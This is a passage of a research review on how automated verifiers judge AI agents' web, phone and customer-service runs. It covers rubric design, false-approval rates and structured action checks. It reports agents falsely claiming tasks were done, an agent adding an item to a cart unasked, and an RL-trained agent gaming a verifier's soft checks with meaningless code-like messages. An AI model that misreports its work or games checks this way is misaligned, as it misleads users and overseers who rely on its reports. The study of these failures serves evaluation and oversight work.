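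Lù and colleagues describe errors that help explain what Rosset and colleagues built. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row and wrote that it was the correct one, and the judge, which received no screenshot, accepted this claim. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but left it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

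### How the verifier works

One task in Rosset and colleagues' appendix is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier judges a run on this task as follows.

1. **Rubric.** A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes the criteria. Here there are three: identify the best face wash according to either magazine, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the critical point but no further. A critical point is a step that commits the user, such as a payment.
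2. **Relevance.** The model rates every screenshot against every criterion. One screenshot from the magazine search scored 10 for the first criterion and 0 for the other two. The last screenshot scored 0, 6 and 10.
3. **Evidence.** For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model writes down what each one shows.
4. **Conditions.** Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. The verifier now uses the evidence to decide which of them count.
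5. **Scoring.** A model scores the rubric twice, once from the text of the agent's actions and once with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invention. In this run the agent lost a point because it had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
6. **Side effects.** A separate pass looks for lasting actions that nobody asked for.
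7. **Outcome.** A last call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

WebVoyager's judge puts all the screenshots into one prompt, where a model can easily overlook the one that matters. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion keeps each prompt short and still covers the whole run. But it takes many model calls, with 65 for a run that had 47 screenshots and three criteria.

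The verifier returns two verdicts. The process score measures how well the agent worked, given what the website allowed:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{maximum points on the criteria that apply}}.$$

A score of at least 0.8 counts as a pass. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

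One task's rubric includes a conditional criterion. The task is to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back on given dates, or to establish that there are no such flights. The rubric gives two points for running the search, seven for establishing whether the flights exist, and four for reporting the seat price, which counts only if they do. The flights existed, and the agent earned all nine points on the first two criteria but only one of the four for the price, for a total of 10 out of 13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the same work on the first two criteria would have scored 9 out of 9.

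The side-effect pass catches actions that no criterion covers. For example, one agent whose task was to compare a coolant sensor's delivery times at two retailers also put the sensor in a shopping cart.

The rubrics also include a rule the user never stated. An agent told to buy something passes if it stops before payment, unless the user explicitly allowed it to pay. The experts in Lù and colleagues' study, by contrast, failed the agent that left the cereal in the cart. The two cases aren't identical, but error rates from different studies are based on different definitions of success.

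### Faults in machine-written rubrics

Rosset and colleagues say that flawed rubrics cause errors that later stages can't easily correct. The most visible flaw is a requirement that the model invents. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite for the coming Saturday, then find songs on Spotify by any of the performers. These are the rubrics for that task from an early version of the verifier and from the improved one, with the points the same agent earned under each.

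| Criterion | Early rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date, time and place | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| Names of the performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for a performer on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five song titles | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify pages | 0/1 | – |
| **Total** | **5/9, fail** | **5/6, pass** |

The agent earned five points both times. Under the early rubric, it failed for omitting a ticket price and links that the user had not requested. Even the improved rubric requires three to five songs, a number the user didn't specify. In all three of the paper's examples of this fault, a correct run failed under the early rubric. Removing invented requirements should therefore mainly reduce false rejections and won't do much about false approvals.

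A second fault is to penalize one mistake several times. In a task about two boy bands, the agent had to find the member with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. A rubric whose later criteria depend on earlier ones would deduct points for the wrong name and again for the net worth. The improved verifier deducts points only for the name and gives credit for the net worth of the person the agent identified. This scores the agent's work fairly, but the user still receives the wrong man's net worth, so the outcome verdict, rather than the score, has to catch the error.

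A rubric is most likely to cause false approvals when its criteria are fitted to what the agent did. In early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. For the cable purchase in the first section, such a call might write "the agent selected a two-metre cable from the search results" and leave out the price comparison. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by writing the rubric in a separate call that was not given the run, the same precaution that improved results in Self-Grounded Verification.

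Rubrics can also test the wrong thing, so an agent can satisfy a criterion with a wrong answer. An automated system that later revised the prompts found rubrics that confused related quantities, such as the number of people who work remotely and the number of remote jobs advertised, and added a rule in response.

A model that writes the rubric from the task alone has to guess what the website or application looks like, so Sun and colleagues let their verifier, VeriCUA, inspect the environment first. To limit invented requirements, they allow a mandatory criterion only if the user's instruction supports it. If a user asks to save a note, the verifier may look up which folder the application uses, but it may not make that folder a condition of success. Compared with a plain judge using the same model, a verifier that could inspect the live machine after the run reduced false approvals from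 15% to 8% on Android tasks, from 28% to 14% on desktop tasks and from 25% to 5% on scientific software. The share of successful runs it approved was 18 points higher on Android tasks, four points lower on desktop tasks and unchanged on scientific software. So the verifier was mostly better at telling failure from success, but it could also read files and databases that the plain judge never saw, and it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rubric.

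### How much of the improvement is real

Rosset and colleagues published their labelled runs as CUAVerifierBench. All the runs come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, in which the agent attempted the tasks by Xue and colleagues. The published rates imply 81 successes and 59 failures in the in-house set, and 17 successes and 89 failures in the Browserbase set.

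The table compares outcome verdicts with the human labels. It includes the researchers' test of the older judges running on GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses. The $d'$ columns are calculated from the two rates.

| Verifier and model | Internal: TPR | False approvals | $d'$ | Browserbase: TPR | False approvals | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 0.8 | 88% | 60% | 0.9 |
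| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 1.4 | 82% | 28% | 1.5 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 1.2 | 88% | 40% | 1.4 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 1.3 | 71% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 2.8 | 69% | 8% | 1.9 |

On the internal set, using GPT-5.2 in the older judges removes most of the gap in false approvals, but it also makes them reject 44% and 57% of the correct runs. WebJudge's $d'$ hardly changes, so the newer model mainly made it stricter. WebVoyager's judge became both stricter and better at telling failures from successes.

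The Universal Verifier is strict too, with a $c$ of 0.9 on the internal set, and it rejects almost a third of the correct runs in both sets. If each older judge's threshold were set to approve 68% of the correct internal runs, as the Universal Verifier does, WebVoyager's judge would approve about 36% of the failures with GPT-4o and 17% with GPT-5.2. WebJudge would approve about 23% with o4-mini and 20% with GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier approves about 1%. The exact figures for the older judges again assume equal spread. Even without that assumption, the Universal Verifier isn't just stricter, because with the same model it approves more correct runs and fewer failures than either older judge.

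The 1% false-approval rate is probably too low. It is an average over three runs on 59 failures, and one more false approval in each run would lower $d'$ from 2.8 to about 2.4. More importantly, the lead author revised the verifier over 32 experiments, checking the versions against the labels of this same set. The in-house annotators also followed the same guidelines that are written into the verifier's prompts. The 8% rate from the outside annotators is a better guide to new runs. On that set, the verifier has about the same TPR as WebJudge with GPT-5.2 and less than a third as many false approvals. But the set has only 17 successes, so each $d'$ has a standard error of nearly 0.4, and the verifier's 0.4 lead over the best older judge could be chance.

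Rosset and colleagues' ablations only partly support their conclusion that the gains come from the verifier's architecture and not from the model. When GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and did the scoring on the internal set, the Universal Verifier had a TPR of 88% and a false-approval rate of 36%. WebVoyager's judge does worse on both measures with the same model. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier's figures were 75% and 15%, again better than WebJudge on both. The design therefore helps with weaker models, but a false-approval rate of 36% is far from zero, and getting close to zero took a stronger model.

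The Universal Verifier's strictness also affects the scores it gives on published benchmarks. Fara-7B succeeds on 75% of WebVoyager's tasks according to WebVoyager's own judge, but on 38% according to the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict. If the error rates from the Browserbase set apply there, the true success rate would be about 49%. WebVoyager's judge would then overstate the agent's success by about 26 percentage points, and the Universal Verifier would understate it by about 11.

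### What the rubric contributes

Rosset and colleagues give several explanations for the verifier's performance. They write that rubric design alone "accounted for roughly half" of the gain in agreement with human labels, but call this observation anecdotal. They based it on the rise in Cohen's kappa to about 0.7 over the 32 experiments. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Elsewhere they attribute the verifier's advantage over the older judges to how it handles screenshots, and in the abstract they credit the cumulative effect of all the design choices.

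The ablations don't isolate the rubric's effect, because none of them removes the rubric while keeping the rest, and none gives the improved rubric to WebJudge. The order of the experiments doesn't help much either, since the same change has more room to raise kappa if it is made early.

The closest evidence comes from two ablations that change which model writes the rubric but keep the same scoring model. In the first, each model scored with rubrics it had written itself, and in the second, it scored with rubrics written by GPT-5.2.

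| Scoring model | Own rubric: TPR | False approvals | GPT-5.2's rubric: TPR | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% | 86% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 15% | 75% | 7% |
| o3 | 80% | 7% | 80% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 5% | 76% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 17% | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 7% | 74% | 3% |

GPT-5.2's rubrics clearly helped o4-mini, whose false approvals fell from nine to four while its TPR stayed the same, and may have helped GPT-5.1. For the other models, the change was tiny or looks like a small shift towards strictness. The choice of scorer mattered much more. With GPT-5.2's rubrics, the false approval rate ranged from 34% when GPT-4o scored the runs to zero when GPT-5.2 did, so a good rubric doesn't make a weak judge reliable. But all the models wrote their rubrics under the same carefully designed instructions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a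 rubric helps over having none, or how much the improved instructions helped over the early ones.

Rubric writing also adds noise. With identical prompts, kappa for the outcome verdict varied between 0.64 and 0.71 from run to run, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to random variation in the rubrics. Several of the changes in their experiments were no larger than this run-to-run variation.

A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, also tried to write the verifier's prompts from scratch, given the design principles but not the earlier prompts. It reached a kappa of 0.55 in about a day, while the human expert had needed three weeks to reach 0.7. The agent's edits mostly tightened the wording for individual failures, whereas the expert had drawn broader rules from the same kind of evidence, for example to separate trivial flaws from critical ones. When the agent started from the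 expert's finished prompts, it improved on them.

### When annotators read the verifier's reasoning

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice. They first judged it from the task, the run and the verifier's rubric without scores. Then they read the verifier's verdicts and reasoning and could revise their own. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). Of those changes, 31 were from success to failure in agreement with the verifier, and one went against it.

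The table above uses the labels people settled on after this second look. Against the first set of labels, the Universal Verifier's false-approval rate was about the same, at 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that people had called successful. The published rates imply that the number of successes fell from 29 to 17 between the two stages. The verifier approved the same number of runs in both, but people regarded fewer of its rejections as mistakes after the second look.

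In some cases the verifier had found a real error. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator passed it, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the filtered results. In another task, the agent had found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator concluded that runs that "looked mostly correct" had often received too much credit.

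So labels from people who look at a run once also contain false approvals, and a verifier that often disagrees with them may be right. Rosset and colleagues found a similar problem in AgentRewardBench when they re-examined 30 runs that its experts had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures.

But people can also defer to a confident explanation. The study couldn't test for this because it had no group that reviewed the runs a second time without the verifier's reasoning, and none that read plausible reasoning for a wrong verdict. If the verifier had mostly pointed out plain errors, the annotators would probably have agreed with each other more afterwards, but agreement rose only slightly. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 21 of 103 runs before and on 18 after.

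This affects two of the paper's claims. The first is that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. With the later labels, the verifier's kappa is 0.58 and the kappa between annotators is 0.53 to 0.57. With the first labels, the verifier's kappa is only 0.39, while two annotators working independently reached 0.57. So when people judge independently, the verifier agrees with them less than they agree with each other.

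The verifier's advantage over the older judges on this set is also uncertain, because its reasoning influenced the labels used to score all of them. The researchers report results on the first labels only for their own verifier. If WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 had approved all 12 of the runs that changed from success to failure, it would have a TPR of about 90% and a false-approval rate of 17% on the first labels. That is a higher $d'$ than the Universal Verifier's 38% and 5%. If it had approved none of them, it would be much worse. The internal set doesn't have this problem, but the team developed the verifier on it.

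### Filtering training data for Fara-1.5

Microsoft uses verifiers like this to decide which recorded runs to train its agents on. False approvals damage a training set more than false rejections do, because the agent learns mistakes from flawed runs, while rejecting a good run only wastes the work of producing it. A verifier that rejects a third of the good runs can therefore be a reasonable choice here.

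*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) combined three verifiers for the first model. One compared the agent's actions and answer with the task, using only text. Another wrote and scored a rubric with the run in view, an arrangement that Rosset and colleagues later abandoned. The third checked the final answer against selected screenshots. Measured against human judgements, the verifiers had a false-approval rate of 16.7% and a false-rejection rate of 18.4%.

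*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the successor, replaced the older verifiers with the Universal Verifier for runs on live websites. Two further checks reject runs with wasted steps and runs that pass a critical point without permission. The filter uses the process score, so the new error rates of 1% and 8%, which are for the outcome verdict, should not be compared with the old 16.7%. Against human labels for process, the Universal Verifier approved 4% of the failures in the internal set and 20% in the Browserbase set. Its $d'$ is 2.5 on the first set and 1.4 on the second, while the older verifiers' is 1.9. These three figures come from different runs and possibly different definitions of success, so it is still unclear whether the new filter admits fewer bad runs.

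A filter on process also admits runs in which the user got nothing. On WebTailBench, Microsoft's benchmark of less common web tasks, the GPT-5.4 agent that produces the training runs passes on process in 80% of tasks and on outcome in 57%. At least 28% of the runs with a good process score therefore fail on outcome. Some of these runs may be useful for training because they show an agent reporting a blocked website instead of inventing a result.

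The nine-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model completed 63% of the tasks by Xue and colleagues, as scored by WebJudge, compared with 34% for Fara-7B. The base model, the training tasks and the agent that produced the training runs had also changed, so the improvement is only weak evidence of the filter's effect. For part of the data, Awadallah and colleagues built their own copies of websites, such as an email service. On these sites, a judge compares the database before and after the run to check whether it changed as the task required. They report that these labels contain fewer errors than the Universal Verifier's, and they prefer such sites whenever a task can run on one.

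## Gaia2: the same criteria given all at once or checked action by action

Meta's research platform ARE (Agents Research Environments) checks every change an agent makes during a run in a simulated environment, rather than comparing the database before and after. Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues introduced the platform in *ARE* (September 2025), together with Gaia2, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. They compared two ways of using the same model as a verifier. The first gave the model all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt. The second used a program that went through the required actions one by one and called the model only for questions that code could not settle. The first approved about a third of the failed runs, and the second approved less than about 1%.

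### A worked solution for every task

The simulated phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar, a cab service and two messaging apps, and the agent operates them through 101 tools. The clock keeps running while the agent works, and events occur that the agent did not cause, such as a friend replying with a different time for a meeting. People wrote 800 scenarios, and Andrews and colleagues derived another 320 from them by adding random errors or replacing the apps with other agents.

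The platform distinguishes read actions, such as searching the inbox, from write actions, such as sending an email, which change something. For each scenario, an annotator records the smallest set of write actions that solves the task, with their arguments, any required order and, where it matters, how long the agent must wait between them. Andrews and colleagues call these "oracle actions". This report calls them reference actions, because the oracle in this experiment is the human labels.

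The verifier ignores read actions, since an agent can find the same information in many ways. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, says the verifier checks whether the agent reaches its goals, not whether it takes the best path. An agent can therefore take any number of read actions, but it also passes if it guesses the right answer without looking anything up.

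### How the verifier works

The verifier compares the agent's write actions with the reference actions as follows.

1. **Count.** Code checks that the agent called each write tool exactly as many times as the reference does. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation of the code, allows one exception, an extra message to the user.
2. **Match.** Code sorts the reference actions so that each comes after the ones it depends on. For each, it looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and that it has not already matched.
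3. **Exact checks.** Code compares the arguments that must be identical. If the agent replied to an email, for instance, it must have replied to the right one.
4. **Soft checks.** A model compares arguments that can differ in wording, such as the text of a message. It receives the task and the two versions of the arguments, along with guidelines for that tool. Separate checks cover matters such as content, tone and the signature, and all of them must pass. If the two versions are identical, the program skips the model.
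5. **Order.** Code confirms that the agent had already carried out every action on which this one depends.
6. **Time.** If the reference specifies a delay, code confirms that the agent's delay was close enough to it.

The run passes only if every reference action has a match. If one doesn't, the verifier reports which action was missing and why each candidate failed.

Some scenarios have several turns. In one from Froger and colleagues' conference talk, the agent schedules calls with Kaitlyn and Adelaide. Adelaide then cancels and Kaitlyn moves her call to another day, so the agent has to update the calendar. The verifier can run at the end of each turn, and the next turn begins only if the last one passed, because after a failed turn the scripted replies might no longer fit what the agent had done.

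### A cab after three minutes

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message each colleague they are meeting that day individually in the Chats app to ask who is supposed to order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent should order one. If there are two colleagues and neither replies, the reference consists of two messages, a cab order 180 seconds later, and a final report to the user. Each of the following invented near misses fails a different check.

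| What the agent does wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Sends one message to a group instead of two individual messages | Count |
| Sends the second message to somebody the user isn't meeting | Exact check on the recipient |
| Asks when the cab will arrive, not who is ordering it | Soft check on the text |
| Orders the cab before writing to the colleagues | Order |
| Orders the cab after two minutes | Time |

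The last mistake is easy to overlook. Both colleagues have their messages and the user has a cab, so a check on the final state of the apps could well pass the run. The time check accepts actions from 5 seconds before the specified delay to 25 seconds after it, so the cab order must come between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages, and an order at 120 seconds fails. A model that judges the whole run in one prompt also receives the times of the actions, but it has to find the right ones, subtract, and apply the permitted window while checking everything else.

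Checking each write action also catches mistakes that the agent later corrects. If an agent puts a meeting in the wrong calendar slot and then moves it to the right one, the final calendar is correct, but the extra write actions make the run fail. Andrews and colleagues want to distinguish such runs from clean ones for safety reasons. A user might not mind a corrected calendar entry, but would probably mind an email to the wrong person followed by an apology.

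### The test on 450 runs

Andrews and colleagues first tested the verifier on copies of the reference actions, altered in ways known either to keep the solution valid or to break it. Such tests only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the team also hand-labelled 450 real runs by agents built on various models.

The baseline was a single prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, the same model the structured verifier used for its soft checks. The prompt printed in Meta's documentation contains the agent's write actions and the reference actions, with their times, arguments and dependencies. Under its rules, both sets of actions should have the same number of calls to each tool, and the order must respect the dependencies. It also has placeholders for time limits and tool-specific criteria. The model must list similarities and differences before giving its verdict.

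| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall (TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Structured verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A precision of 0.53 means that almost half of the runs approved by the single prompt had failed. The false-approval rate is not in the published table, but it follows from the other three figures. As before, $s$ is the share of runs that succeeded, $F$ the false-approval rate and $R$ the false-rejection rate. Let $P$ be the precision and $A$ the agreement. The share of approved work that is wrong is $1-P$, so the first section's formula for that share rearranges to

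$$(1-s)F = s(1-R)\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

Disagreements with the labels are either false rejections or false approvals, so $1-A = sR + (1-s)F$. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$s = \frac{1-A}{R + (1-R)\frac{1-P}{P}}, \qquad F = \frac{s}{1-s}\,(1-R)\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

For the single prompt, $R(1-P)/P$ is 0.83 × 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.736. So $s$ is 0.28 / (0.17 + 0.736) = 0.309, and $F$ is (0.309 / 0.691) × 0.736 = 0.33. For the structured verifier, the same steps give $s$ = 0.336 and $F$ = 0.005.

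Both verifiers judged the same runs, so the two values of $s$ should be equal, and they differ only because the published figures are rounded. Rounding barely affects the single prompt, whose false-approval rate must be between 32% and 34%. It affects the structured verifier more, since a disagreement of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the formula alone allows rates from 0.2% to 1.1%. The single prompt's value of $s$ narrows this range because it implies about 139 successes and 311 failures, and with those numbers a precision of 0.99 is possible only with one or two false approvals. The structured verifier therefore approved about 0.3% or 0.6% of the failures and rejected about seven successes. The single prompt approved about 102 failures and rejected about 24 successes.

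The structured verifier approved more of the successful runs and far fewer of the failed ones, so it isn't just stricter. Its $d'$ is above 4, compared with 1.4, although the higher value is imprecise because it depends on only one or two false approvals.

The difference would also matter when comparing agents. According to the structured verifier, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed 42% of Gaia2 in 2025, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 4%. If those figures are right and the single prompt's error rates were the same for every agent, their scores under the single prompt would have been about 54% and 35%, half as far apart.

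### Having the criteria and applying them

The lenient verifier already had the criteria, in the form of reference actions that amount to a full solution. This is more than the rubrics and task descriptions in the previous sections provide. It still approved a third of the failures, so putting explicit criteria in a verifier's prompt is not enough to prevent false approvals, at least with this model. A similar mistake, on a smaller scale, was made by the verifier that approved a purchase even though it had detected that the agent had not compared the prices of red blankets.

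Andrews and colleagues don't analyse the false approvals, so the cause is uncertain. Froger and colleagues say that a model given a whole event log tends to hallucinate and lose track. The prompt may also have contributed. It has the model judge whether the agent's actions match the reference "within acceptable tolerance limits" and explain whether they "critically differ", so the model can find a discrepancy and still approve the run. The structured verifier fails the run if even one action is unmatched.

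The structured verifier differs from the single prompt in more than applying the criteria one at a time, so the experiment doesn't establish that criteria work better when applied that way. The structured verifier also uses code to count actions, make exact comparisons, do the arithmetic on times and combine the results. If most of the failed runs had a missing or extra action, the count alone would have rejected most of them without any call to a model. Andrews and colleagues don't report two tests that would help: adding the results of the code checks to the single prompt, and asking the model about each pair of actions separately with no code checks.

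Changing the model inside the structured verifier made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, agreement was 0.96, precision 0.98 and recall 0.89, which implies two or three false approvals. Both models rejected more successful runs than Llama did, perhaps because the team had tuned the prompts for Llama. Andrews and colleagues tried the single prompt only with Llama 3.3 70B. A current model would probably do better with it, since the best plain judges of 2026 approved only about a tenth of the failures on ordinary web, phone and desktop runs, without any reference solution.

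The labels may also favour the structured verifier. The annotators recorded the outcome that the verifier was expected to give, which may differ from whether the user got what they wanted. If an agent solved the task in a valid way that the reference didn't include, an annotator following the benchmark's rules would label it a failure, and the verifier's rejection would count as correct. The 5% false-rejection rate could therefore be lower than the true share of good work that the verifier rejects.

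### An agent that learned to fool the soft checks

Andrews and colleagues also used the verifier to train an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for runs that passed. In tasks that asked for information, the agent learned to send messages filled with increasingly complex code-like text. The messages didn't answer the question, but the model doing the soft checks accepted them.

These tasks were the most vulnerable part of the benchmark. The only write action they require is the final message to the user, so checks on counts, order and times provide almost no protection, and the verdict depends on how the model judges that message. The model accepted bad messages even though it had the correct answer for comparison. The team added another soft check for whether a message is sensible at all, regardless of the task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented others.

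The 450 labelled runs came from agents working on the benchmark, and Andrews and colleagues don't describe any of those agents as trained against the verifier. The false-approval rate, below 1% on these runs, may be higher for an agent that has had thousands of attempts to find the verifier's weaknesses. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless uses the verifier to train agents on Gaia2, with a reward of 1 if every reference action matches and 0 otherwise.

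### What the reference actions cost

A person has to solve every task before the verifier can judge it. One annotator writes the task and its reference actions, two others solve it independently, and a fourth checks that all three solutions agree. If they don't, the fourth annotator can make the task more specific or reject it. The team then runs agents on the scenario. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible or badly specified. A graphical editor made annotation about five times faster, but the annotators still struggled to write search tasks that the best models could not solve.

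This effort can be worthwhile for a benchmark or a training set, where the same scenario is used for many runs. But the method is a poor fit for supervising an agent on a new user request, because anyone able to write the reference actions would already know what to do. A model-written rubric, like those of the Universal Verifier, is less exact but doesn't require solving the task first.

The verifier also accepts only one set of write actions. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails, even if the user would have accepted either. An agent that emails two people separately would also fail if the reference sends them a single email. Andrews and colleagues reduce this problem by having annotators state the user's preferences precisely in the task. Real requests are often vaguer, so the verifier would probably reject more good work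 outside the benchmark.

Checks written by models can have the same fault. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written verifiers that were selected because they had rejected valid solutions, so the sample can't show how common such errors are. Some rejected a permitted way of representing the answer, and others rejected tool calls that the user had authorised. In half of these verifiers, the faulty check had passed the tests that the model wrote for it, because those tests used only solutions that the check allowed.

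## Customer-service agents: checks after the run and checks before each tool call

Companies that use customer-service agents usually have a written policy on matters such as who may have a refund or change a flight. The policy can serve as a criterion for every request, so nobody has to solve each task in advance as Gaia2's annotators did. A verifier can check the agent's work after the conversation, or before each action that changes the customer's records. In two studies of checks after the run, verifiers approved many failures. PolicyGuard, which checks actions beforehand, did better. When its prompt included the policy and a checklist, agents built on three models correctly handled all 24 forbidden requests in a test set on every attempt. With only the policy in the prompt, they did little better than with no verifier.

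### A simulated customer and a hidden database

Most of this evidence comes from one family of benchmarks. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change a database that it can't see directly. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

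In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows either a return or an exchange on an order, but not both. Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain 54.04 and 41.64.

The oracle is a script that compares the final database with the one the correct actions would produce and searches the messages for any required figures. Yao and colleagues worded each customer's instructions so that only one final database is correct. They point out that a run can pass this check and still break the policy, for example if the agent makes the return without asking Davis to confirm it.

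A second version, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. In these, the customer can also use tools, as in technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents.

### Agents that report success when they have failed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight models, including 1,730 failed runs. A failed run counted as a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed completion without admitting a problem or handing the customer over to a person. Advani identified these messages by searching for typical phrases, and a human check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The definition covers both an agent that reports a refund it never made and one that truthfully reports a refund but made a mistake elsewhere.

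About 36% of the failed runs, or 6% of all runs, were false successes. The share of failed runs that were false successes varied from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks that it had. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps, the range was 67% to 89% for four older models. That range covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, from the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure.

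False successes made up nearly half of the failures in retail and airline tasks but only 3% in telecom. Advani suggests that a customer who can check the result independently may discourage false claims of success, but this is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one such domain and 15 cases.

### What model judges reward

Advani then tested whether five model judges could tell false successes from real ones. The plain prompt was a question about whether the agent had completed the user's task. Another prompt added a checklist covering whether the agent had made all the required calls, whether those calls had succeeded and matched the request, whether the agent had obtained any necessary confirmations, and whether there were errors, refusals or hand-offs. A third prompt supplied the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions.

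The table shows the area under the curve, which is how often the judge ranks a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success. Chance is 50%, and each figure has a standard error of about four points.

| Judge | Plain question | General checklist | Task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 54% | 53% |
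| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 52% | – |
| o3-mini | 48% | 52% | – |

On average, the checklist made no difference. Like other general rubrics, it doesn't specify which calls the task required. Its last item is also misleading because it treats a refusal as a warning sign, although refusing is the correct response under the policy in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Even the plain question asks whether the agent did what the user requested, so a judge may well mark a correct refusal as a failure. Some of the poor scores may therefore come from a prompt that defines success differently from the oracle.

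The specification did little better, though it should have fixed that. Advani concludes that the judges have the information they need but fail to use it. Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem on Gaia2, even with a full solution in its prompt.

Advani attributes the poor performance to judges rewarding confident closing messages. Three judges rated runs that ended with a claim of success 27 to 36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, though other differences between the runs could have contributed. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the last message of failed runs so that it claimed success. Two judges each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. But deleting the closing message raised the area under the curve by only about three points on average, so confident endings mislead judges in some runs but don't explain most of the poor performance.

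On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls, and Advani reports that they took longer sequences as a sign of completion. Their best area under the curve was 54%, but this is a weak measure of their accuracy because it compares false successes with failures that the agent admitted. All of these runs failed, so a perfect judge would reject every one and score about 50%.

### Simple text classifiers

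Advani also trained a classifier that counts words and word pairs in a run, such as "successfully" and "refund of". It takes about a millisecond per run. If people review the 10% of runs that the classifier ranks as most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. Reviewing 5% of runs finds 51% with the classifier and 6% with the judge, and reviewing 20% finds 89% and 25%. The classifier therefore seems to help reviewers find roughly four to eight times as many false successes for the same number of runs reviewed.

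That comparison is not quite fair, because about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. These shares equal the review rate times the precision, divided by the share of false successes found. When almost half the runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. With the same error rates on a test set with 7% false successes, the judge would find about 16% of them.

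The classifier's 72% is probably also an overestimate. It is consistent with the 94% area under the curve that the classifier reached when runs of the same task appeared in both the training and test data. On new tasks, the area was 83%, which would correspond to finding roughly 45%, still about three times as many as the judge found. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the area fell below 70%.

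The classifier has no criterion and doesn't check whether the agent did anything correctly. At the 10% review rate, half of the runs it flagged were fine. It can help people decide which runs to read, but not which to accept.

### A verifier that reads the last eight messages

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a minimal check after the run. A harness is the software that plans a model's work, runs its tools and checks the result. The verifier was the same model as the agent. It read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters, and rejected the run by answering "INCOMPLETE". It had no access to the policy or the database, and no criterion written for the task.

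On 229 retail runs, the verifier rejected 83 of the 137 failures and 16 of the 92 successes. It didn't reject the other 54 failures, which were 39% of all failures. In six of those, the agent never claimed to have finished, which leaves 48 false approvals. Of the accepted runs, 39% were wrong, compared with 59% without the check. The check cost less than one cent per run.

These totals hide large differences between models, which one can work out from the published rates.

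| Agent and verifier | Tasks completed | Failures presented as finished | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
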